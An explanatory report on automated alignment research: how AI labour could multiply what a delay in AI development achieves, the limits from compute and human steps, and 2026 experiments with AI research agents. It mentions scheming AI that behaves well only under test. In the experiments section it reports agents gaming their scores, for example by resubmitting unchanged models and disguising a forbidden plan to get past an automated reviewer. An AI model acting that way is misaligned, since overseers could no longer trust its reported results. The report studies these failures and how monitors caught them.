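# How automated alignment research changes when extra time matters

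## Alignment research, automation and the value of extra time

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check it. Alignment researchers design training methods, build tests to expose bad behaviour, develop tools for reading what happens inside a model, and debate what would count as good evidence that a system is safe. Until a few years ago, people did all of this work, but several developers and research groups now expect AI systems to take over most of it. If they are right, a few weeks at the right moment could yield more research than years of human effort, which would change how long a delay in AI development needs to be and when it should come.

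Current training methods rely heavily on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so such methods will not carry over to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice will struggle to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If raters cannot follow a model's work, they end up rewarding whatever answers look convincing.

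Scheming makes this worse. A scheming AI covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, so it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Good test results are then weaker evidence of alignment, especially for the systems best at recognising tests.

### Three cases of difficulty

Nobody knows how much research alignment needs. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reproduces a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five grades of difficulty, one of which is comparable to the Apollo programme. The post's author thinks uncertainty about the true grade explains much of the disagreement among experts, and guesses that the field is 10–20% of the way to solving alignment, though there is no agreed measure of the total work required. In 2023 Anthropic used a coarser division into optimistic scenarios, where current techniques are enough, intermediate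 ones, which need substantial further work, and pessimistic ones, where alignment is impossible.

For the question of delay it helps to sort the possibilities by what a given delay would achieve:

- **Solved without delay.** The research that developers would do anyway is enough. Extra time adds a margin of safety at most.
- **Solved only with delay.** The research falls short on the default schedule, and the extra time makes up the difference.
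- **Not solved even with delay.** The problem needs more than the extra time can supply.

The middle case is the range where delay matters, and its borders depend on how long the delay is. A problem out of reach with three extra months may be well within reach with ten extra years. The borders also depend on who is doing the work. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates the inherent difficulty of the problem from the competence of the people working on it. A careful developer could solve a problem that a careless one could not.

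In the hard case, either some amount of research would be enough but developers do not get that far, or no amount of research at the level of the best human experts would ever be enough. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He thinks the remaining options would then be never to build superintelligence, or to look for enhanced human researchers, for example through whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on computers). Automated research would still be useful, because it could produce evidence that the problem is this hard and so give people a reason to stop.

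People disagree about how much weight the middle case deserves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that anyone who admits that humanity's survival might realistically require holding AI development back, but still opposes doing so, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. An opponent can answer that no such scenario is realistic. The argument also does not establish how wide the middle case is, or how much would be lost through restraint in the other two cases.

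### What automation changes

While humans do all the research, one extra calendar year adds one research-year, meaning the alignment progress that today's human researchers make in a year. It matters little whether the extra year comes early or late.

AI labour breaks this equality. The research multiplier is how many times faster research advances with AI labour than with today's human researchers alone. At an illustrative multiplier of ten, a research-year takes a little over five weeks. But the multiplier applies only during the window, the period in which frontier AI (the most capable systems in existence) can do much of the alignment research and people can still trust it or check it effectively.

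Suppose human researchers complete *H* research-years before the window opens, the window lasts *T* years, and AI labour multiplies research by *m* during it, for a total of *H* + *mT* research-years. A delay of *d* years inside the window adds *md* to the total, while the same delay beforehand adds only about *d*. A delay inside the window therefore puts a problem that needs *R* research-years in the middle case when *H* + *mT* < *R* ≤ *H* + *m*(*T* + *d*). The central claim is that when *m* is large, the outcome depends mostly on how long developers spend near the frontier with good AI researchers, and much less on the calendar years before that.

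Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He used to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, but now thinks that is the wrong question. Building an AI that can safely do expert-level alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which is the more demanding product. So if humans could do the whole job, they could also build the AI researcher and then finish with its help. But humans might be able to build the AI researcher even if they couldn't do the rest alone. On this view, the important questions are how hard it is to get a safe AI researcher and how much work it can do before something goes wrong.

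The formula's obvious weakness is that it treats all research as interchangeable. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* credits Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of such plans, with the objection that some necessary pieces of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if others go faster. If one necessary step takes two years however many AI researchers work on it, a two-month pause at the frontier will not be long enough to complete it, and the earlier calendar years become valuable again. The central claim therefore depends on the assumption that the slowest necessary step also speeds up.

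### From a 2022 proposal to the present plan

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the most basic version of a product that is still worth releasing. He meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. Humans would only have to solve enough of the problem to get useful and reliable help. Leike thought this feasible largely because judging a piece of work tends to be easier than producing it, a point he repeated in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A team that can recognise a good idea can have a machine generate many and keep the best.

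Early reactions to the proposal already contained much of the later debate. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the Alignment Forum's link to the proposal, thought getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly, but saw many ways delegation could fail and wanted human work to continue in advance. Others worried that the same tool would speed up AI capabilities research at least as much. Leike had acknowledged this risk but argued that machine-learning research was heading toward automation anyway.

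OpenAI took up the proposal. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists three strands of the company's earlier alignment work: training with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluators, and training AI to do alignment research. In July 2023 the company formed a team called Superalignment to focus on the third, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host of AXRP summarised the plan as first building a trustworthy AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, then having it work out whatever remains.

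OpenAI gave the team a four-year deadline, which would have expired in July 2027, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the announcement. The work had three parts. The team would develop training signals for tasks that humans find hard to judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would validate the resulting model by automating the search for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them.

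The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work, who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that management routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of them added that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a steady share every year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions, but Leike said publicly on leaving that his team had at times struggled for compute. The episode is little evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, since the team closed long before it could have built its AI researcher.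 It is more relevant to the plan's resource needs, because automation cannot multiply research output without computing power to run the AI researchers and their experiments.

Researchers continued to discuss the plan after the team ended. Carlsmith gave it its most careful definition in 2025, using "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that can safely do every kind of thinking that alignment research requires, at least as well as the best human experts. That is a higher bar than Leike's original wording, under which a system could qualify by accelerating the work without covering all of it. By May 2026 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute was describing automation as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper that is mostly a warning about it. A summary of the paper, published under the same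 title (2026), sketches how such a plan might begin. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. They then use the agents to assemble increasingly sophisticated evidence that each new generation is safe.

### Assistant, supervised researcher, handoff

People use "automated alignment research" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what they demand of the AI.

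An AI assistant takes over pieces of a human's work, such as writing code or searching the literature. The human still chooses the questions and interprets the results. This arrangement requires little trust in the AI, but it limits how much faster the research can go. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week, an assistant that codes instantly can at most double their pace.

A supervised AI researcher proposes, runs and interprets the work, and humans check some or all of its output. Carlsmith's alignment MVP can fit this description. He stresses that human checking need not delay the research, which could run continuously while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. Most of the large multipliers in this debate depend on something like this arrangement or the next one.

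Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems run research, make safety decisions and build successors without checking each step. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of automated alignment research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is closer to the broader sense. It describes deferring to AIs on nearly all the work of developing and aligning successor systems, as well as on handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. The change can be gradual. Developers might defer to an AI on one kind of task while keeping safeguards on another that would hold even if the AI were scheming. Full deference begins when no such safeguards remain and humans rely on the AI for everything.

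Confusing coding assistants, supervised AI researchers and full handoff to AI leads to bad inferences. A measured speed-up from coding assistants does not show that anyone could safely hand the research over to AI, and a good argument against handoff is not an argument against supervised AI researchers.

### What the claim needs

A short delay can achieve as much as a long one only if the multiplier is high for alignment research in particular. AI labour could easily speed up capabilities research first. *Will we get automated alignment research* predicts this order, mainly because capabilities researchers more often have a clear signal of success for an AI to work towards. In that case, developers would reach dangerous systems sooner, while alignment research was still moving at near human speed.

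The work also has to be checkable, or the AI that produces it has to be trustworthy. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual questions, where they have little besides their own reasoning to rely on. Scheming raises the standard, since checks that catch honest mistakes may miss deliberate sabotage. The UK institute's researchers argue that even AI agents with no hidden aims could produce safety assessments that are compelling and catastrophically wrong. A high multiplier on such work would increase people's confidence more quickly than it improved safety.

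A developer with an excellent AI researcher could still fail by giving it too little time to work within the window. The time available depends largely on the developer's lead, which is how long it could stop advancing before its nearest rival caught up. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a leading company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would spend most of that lead on a pause shortly before handoff and keep the rest, because the AI systems that take over will need time to align their successors. Carlsmith wants automation partly because he doubts that the world will manage a very long pause, but he still considers extra time extremely valuable once automation arrives.

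## How AI labour changes what a month of delay is worth

A delay inside the window adds research-years equal to its length in years times the research multiplier. With only human researchers, a three-month delay adds 0.25 research-years. It adds 2.5 at a multiplier of 10, 25 at 100, and 125 at 500. These multipliers are illustrative, and the table shows the research-years added.

| Length of delay | 1x | 10x | 100x | 500x |
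|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 42 |
| Three months | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 125 |
| One year | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |

Suppose developers would complete 5 research-years of alignment work without any delay. If humans do all the research, a year's delay brings the total to 6, so the delay turns failure into success only if the problem needs between 5 and 6 research-years. If AI labour makes research 100 times as fast, a month's delay brings the total to about 13.3, which covers a range of difficulty about eight times as wide.

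How much this improves the odds depends on how likely each level of difficulty is. Suppose someone thinks alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 research-years and spreads their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 are equally likely. They would put the chance that the answer lies between 5 and 6 at under 3%, and between 5 and 13.3 at about 14%. A second month at 100x would extend the range to 21.7 and add only another 7 percentage points, so even at a constant multiplier the first month is worth more than the second. Someone confident that the problem needs many thousands of research-years would see almost no value in either month.

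### Where a multiplier of 500 comes from

A LessWrong post roughly estimates the multiplier needed under the ai2040 plan for a leading company with a few months' lead. The post, which condenses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's case for the plan, supposes that a reckless rival is three months away from runaway progress in AI software. To handle that safely, the leading company might need breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy that amount to 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. Making that much progress in three months would take a multiplier of 100 to 500.

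The post then multiplies three factors to show that AI labour could supply this. AI systems would think 50 times as fast as people, going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers would add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock would add a factor of 3. The product, 1,500 to 3,000, is three to six times what the hardest version of the workload requires and 15 to 30 times what the easiest one does. The post also lists expected gains from better coordination and from tracking which ways of reasoning make accurate predictions, but doesn't quantify them.

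Some of this slack may come from double counting. The factor for the number of workers is already heavily discounted, since a hundredfold increase in workers produces only a 10- to 20-fold increase in output. The factor for working around the clock is more doubtful. Counting the longer hours separately makes sense if "50 times as fast" refers to the speed of thought while working, but if it refers to output per calendar day, it already includes nights and weekends, and the product falls to between 500 and 1,000. In his own essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as humans. With 30 in place of 50, and no separate factor for hours, the product is 300 to 600.

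Running AIs faster also uses chips that could run more of them. A hundred thousand AIs that think 50 times as fast as people and work three times the hours do as much thinking as 15 million people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. A workforce equivalent to 15 million people is therefore conceivable, but it might take up much of the company's compute and leave little for experiments.

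The AI researchers are also unlikely to get the full three months. If training and evaluating them takes two of those months, a multiplier of 1,500 yields 125 research-years in the remaining one, the top of the estimated workload. The estimate therefore leaves a large margin for error if the job needs 25 years of progress, but almost none if it needs 125. It also assumes that the AIs don't wait for humans to check their work. The post's guess is that people using AI-assisted oversight might manage a multiplier of 10, but not 100.

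### Steps that stay at human speed

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. Let *h* be the share of the work that still happens at human speed, and let *s* be the speed-up on everything else. A job that used to take one year now takes *h* years for the human part and (1 − *h*)/*s* years for the rest. The effective multiplier is the old time divided by the new time:

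effective multiplier = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With *s* = 500 and *h* = 10%, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0018 years, so the effective multiplier is about 9.8. Faster AI would barely help, because people would still do 10% of the work, which caps the multiplier at 10. If people cut their share to 1%, the multiplier rises to about 83.

| Share left at human speed | AI part 20x faster | AI part 500x faster |
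|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 17 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 334 |
| None | 20 | 500 |

If AI researchers work 500 times as fast as humans, a three-month delay is worth 125 research-years only if nothing waits for a person. If a tenth of the work still happens at human speed, the delay is worth about 2.5 research-years. Even a 100-fold speedup would require people to do less than about 0.8% of the work, or 16 hours of a 2,000-hour working year.

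If people do their part while the AIs carry on, the total time is the longer of the two parts instead of their sum, so overlap can at most halve the total time. With *h* at 1% and *s* at 500, perfect overlap raises the multiplier from 83 to 100. Larger gains require less human work, or research that can go ahead whether or not the human work ever gets done.

Companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step a company hands over to AI brings a larger speed-up than the one before. At *s* = 500, cutting the human share from 50% to 40% raises the multiplier from 2.0 to 2.5, while cutting it from 10% to zero raises it from 9.8 to 500. The paper also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Removing that wait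 could make a session up to five times faster, but not necessarily the research, because one person can run several sessions at once.

Greenblatt uses Amdahl's law to argue against waiting for more capable AI before handing over. In the Redwood Research essay he says it matters little whether the AIs in charge work 20 or 500 times as fast, because humans will already have needed at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely. He is right for small workloads. After three months of human preparation, one research-year adds 18 days at 20x and less than a day at 500x. But 25 research-years, the low end of the LessWrong estimate, would add 15 months at 20x and 18 days at 500x. Greenblatt answers that the first AIs could decide to hand over to more capable successors, after studying the question for what would be a long time by human standards. The slower AIs would then not have to finish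 the whole workload, but they would have to judge correctly when a successor is safe.

### Compute, training runs and crowding

Even research with no human steps is limited by computing power, because experiments need chips and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models research as a production process in which labour and computing power are separate inputs. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's elasticity equals its share of total spending. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training frontier models went on researchers' pay.

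Suppose research output grows with the one-third power of labour while the supply of chips stays fixed. Five hundred times as much labour would then produce only about 8 times as much research, compared with about 63 times if the exponent were two-thirds. Alignment may be closer to the second case, since Redwood Research expects extra thinking, relative to extra compute, to help the work of keeping AIs aligned and competent more than it helps capabilities research. Nobody has measured the exponent for alignment. Even for AI research in general, Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, and they call it inconclusive. If labour replaces compute poorly, the exponent falls as labour becomes abundant, and even the eightfold estimate is too high.

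Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can last three months or more. If developers can test an alignment method only by training a new frontier model from scratch, they will not get a result during a one-month delay, whether at 10x or 500x. They can avoid part of this problem by repeatedly modifying a model whose main training is complete, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

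The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale whenever one result depends on an earlier one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines generation time, the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. It shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement each time around. The paper is about AI improving AI, but alignment research also goes in rounds. If designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the results takes at least a week, a month contains at most about four rounds. A larger workforce can try thousands of ideas in each round, but an idea that depends on the results of round four still has to wait for them.

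Large workforces have diminishing returns because researchers duplicate each other's work and struggle to divide up the most valuable problems. The LessWrong estimate accounts for this, but not for problems getting harder as researchers solve the easy ones first, which Chan and colleagues describe as a common pattern in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. During a halt in scaling, AI researchers would not get smarter and, on fixed hardware, their numbers would not grow much. As the problems got harder, each research-year of progress would therefore take longer than the last, and multiplying the delay by the multiplier would overstate what a long delay achieves.

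### When capabilities research speeds up too

The same AI systems can also work on making AI more capable, which could cancel the benefit. Let *m* be the multiplier for alignment research and *c* the multiplier for capabilities research. A capability step that would take today's human researchers one year takes 1/*c* years with AI labour, and alignment research produces *m*/*c* research-years in that time.

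If both multipliers are 100, the step takes less than four days and alignment gets one research-year done, the same amount per step as if humans did the research on both sides. If alignment runs at 10x and capabilities at 100x, each step comes with only 0.1 research-years of alignment, a tenth of what human researchers would have done.

If AI labour speeds up alignment research 10x and capabilities research 100x, three months without a halt to scaling advance alignment by 2.5 years' worth of human progress and capabilities by 25. With a halt, alignment still advances by 2.5 years' worth, or somewhat more if it takes over the chips that capabilities research was using, while capabilities stay where they are. Most of the benefit comes from stopping capabilities from advancing, because alignment research then only has to be good enough for existing systems, instead of for systems 25 years' worth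 of progress ahead of them.

The AI researchers have to keep working during the halt. If a moratorium also switched them off, the alignment multiplier would return to 1, and a month would again be worth a twelfth of a research-year. People use the word "pause" both for stopping the training of more capable models, which preserves the multiplier, and for stopping the use of the best existing models, which removes it.

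Without a halt, developers could still improve the ratio by speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research, or by giving alignment a larger share of their resources. Suppose alignment gets 10% of a company's AI labour and compute, and capabilities research gets 90%. An even split would give alignment five times as much and cut capabilities to five-ninths of what it had. If output is proportional to resources, *m*/*c* rises ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9 in the example. If returns diminish so that output grows only with the square root of resources, it rises to 0.3. Even after this very large shift, the company would still do less alignment research per capability step than human researchers would have done.

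Greenblatt examines the same trade-off by comparing the effort it takes to keep each new generation of AIs aligned and competent enough to stay in charge with the effort it takes to make that generation more capable. He calls the ratio a tax. In the Redwood Research essay, he says the tax could be negligible if someone finds scalable methods before the handoff, or as high as ten times the capability effort. At *c* = 100, a tax of ten would stretch a one-year capability step from under 4 days to about 40. That would still be very fast by human standards, but a company with a rival close behind might not have 40 days.

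He expects the tax to fall as thinking becomes more plentiful relative to computing power. Overall, he guesses that AIs that start out sufficiently aligned would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He puts a question mark on that figure, which covers only what happens after a successful handoff. The months humans spend reaching the handoff are in addition to that lead.

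The ratio also determines how much alignment research a lead allows. If a rival is one year of human-pace progress behind and speeds up by the same factor *c* as the leader, it catches up 1/*c* years after the leader stops advancing capabilities. In that time, the leader completes *m*/*c* research-years of alignment work. With *m* = 10 and *c* = 100, what used to be a one-year lead gives the leader time for 0.1 research-years.

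### How fast capabilities research could become

Much of the dispute about *c* concerns a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems drive very fast AI progress by improving AI software on roughly fixed hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that once AI fully automated the research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the supply of hardware stopped growing.

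Whether AI progress would accelerate after full automation depends on the balance between two effects. Better software gives a developer more and better AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a quantity called returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows after full automation; if it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace; if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite an analysis of historical data with central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

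Alignment research would then need to reach a multiplier of 10 within the same year and a half just to keep the amount of research per capability step from falling. But the two conditions are demanding. The paper calls the evidence on compute mixed and says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. It adds that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion would not be possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow.

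Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion about the present. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, for which they use 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
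- the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5;
- the increase in research effort from one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability.

The third number, the gain per point, is the least certain. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper compares this threshold with an estimate based on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper describes fourfold as very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but it also suggests that the gain per point is rising.

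The threshold is sensitive to the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples, which covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For the whole process of building a model, the paper lists one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. Using tenfold in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, doubles the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would already exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calibration is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, and weaker evidence about how far off it is.

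The return to research in this model is essentially the same quantity as *r* in the analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. Its value is 1 in this model and 1.2 to 1.9 in that analysis. After full automation, even this small difference determines whether progress is steady or runaway, and the data are not good enough to show which value is right.

Other models also include growth outside software. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time, within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. By Ord's argument, though, the feedback loop would also have to keep getting shorter, and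 three-month training runs would prevent this unless developers found a way to do without them.

The upper end is even less certain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), one of its authors agreed that the paper's range for the ultimate limits of software was too narrow, and that a wider range would make really dramatic outcomes more probable. Forecasters were more sceptical, even of a moderate acceleration. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 8%.

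None of these estimates gives a value for alignment research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. One of the economic models fits the prediction that capabilities research will speed up first because its signals of success are clearer. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks with easily verified results, such as software development and mathematics, than for AI abilities in general.

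Their model also gives a reason for doubt. If an AI system's efficiency depends on two processes and AI improves only one of them, progress speeds up and then stalls, because the other process ends up using nearly all of the remaining resources. Capabilities research could stall this way if AI is good at making existing designs run faster but bad at inventing new ones. The frontier would then slow without anyone agreeing to a halt, while developers still had highly productive AI researchers. Alignment research could catch up during that time, provided it did not stall on the same kind of work.

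## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

The most direct evidence on how much AI can speed up alignment research comes from three experiments in 2026 in which AI agents did the research themselves. All three came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and in each the agents had a numerical score to improve. They did well, although the headline numbers overstate their advantage over human researchers. None of the experiments tested the agents on open-ended questions, which have no such score.

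### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Researchers use weak-to-strong supervision as a small-scale way to study how to supervise AI systems smarter than their supervisors. A weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The strong model can end up anywhere from no better than its teacher to as good as it would have been with correct labels.

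Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in April in which Claude looked for better ways of doing this. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, a strong model that gets 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, which is a PGR of 0.75.

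Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods on a pair of small open models, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum and submitted methods to a server that returned a PGR for each one. The agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000 for tokens and training, or $22 an hour for each agent.

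People did little during those five days, but their preparation mattered. The team pointed each agent in a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and ended at a little under three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed workflow was worse and badly hurt progress, whereas agents left to themselves ran small tests before committing to large ones.

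Some agents also looked for ways around the task. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task that involved judging whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Both tricks could raise the score without showing how to supervise a stronger model. The researchers could still follow what the agents had done, so they caught these entries and disqualified them.

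The winning methods also depended on the models and data the agents had worked with. The best method's PGR of 0.97 came from chat tasks. It transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but reached only 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests that the trial may have been too simple, since it tested one idea with a basic scoring method, but it also says that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given. This is a serious limit for anyone counting on a short delay, because the systems that need aligning will be frontier models, and a method that works only on small models leaves much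 of the alignment work still to be done.

### Repairing known failures

The other two Fellows experiments used agents to fix specific faults in a model's behaviour. Normally a person defines the desired behaviour, builds a training set, retrains the model and repeats the cycle until the fix works. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated most of this cycle. The system starts with a single example of bad behaviour. One agent guesses what kinds of request trigger it, generates harmful requests and similar but harmless ones, and refines its guesses based on the results. A second agent fine-tunes the model, adjusting the settings and the mix of training data over 30 rounds.

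The system reduced the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 68% to 42% on an established benchmark. The model's political neutrality score rose from 46% to 70%, and its scores on two tests of general capability barely changed. The system was much less effective on a Llama model of similar size. That model lost its other skills easily, so the agent filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary data, and the sycophancy rate fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with other models and simpler training recipes, but not with human researchers working on the same faults, so the results can't be used to calculate a multiplier over human researchers.

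A larger experiment in August included human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. They then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so the main runs on all ten faults would have cost at most about $9,600, plus the chips for training and testing.

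The score was the fraction by which training closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The evaluator combined three to five public benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements were real. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every fault when tested with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. These tests make the August result more reliable than the April one. Part of this success was due to people, who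 had chosen a varied set of benchmarks for each fault. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The fixes also seem to have reduced the models' capabilities somewhat. Anthropic's summary says that Claude found fixes without degrading capabilities, but scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The experiment rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear, which with 200 test prompts requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

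The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the original report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures. The later text also no longer calls the benchmarks objective, and in places it says the methods "largely" preserve general capability where the original said they preserve it.

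Cheating was rarer than the April experiment might have suggested. A monitor read the agents' work, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

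In another test, a weaker model helped align a stronger one, as the plans for automated alignment require. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

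This is a better result on a production-grade model than the April method achieved, but it is a narrow one. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covered only the ten faults, whereas Anthropic's production training must also address others, such as political bias. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the test is weak evidence about aligning a successor much more capable than its teacher.

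### Agents against human researchers

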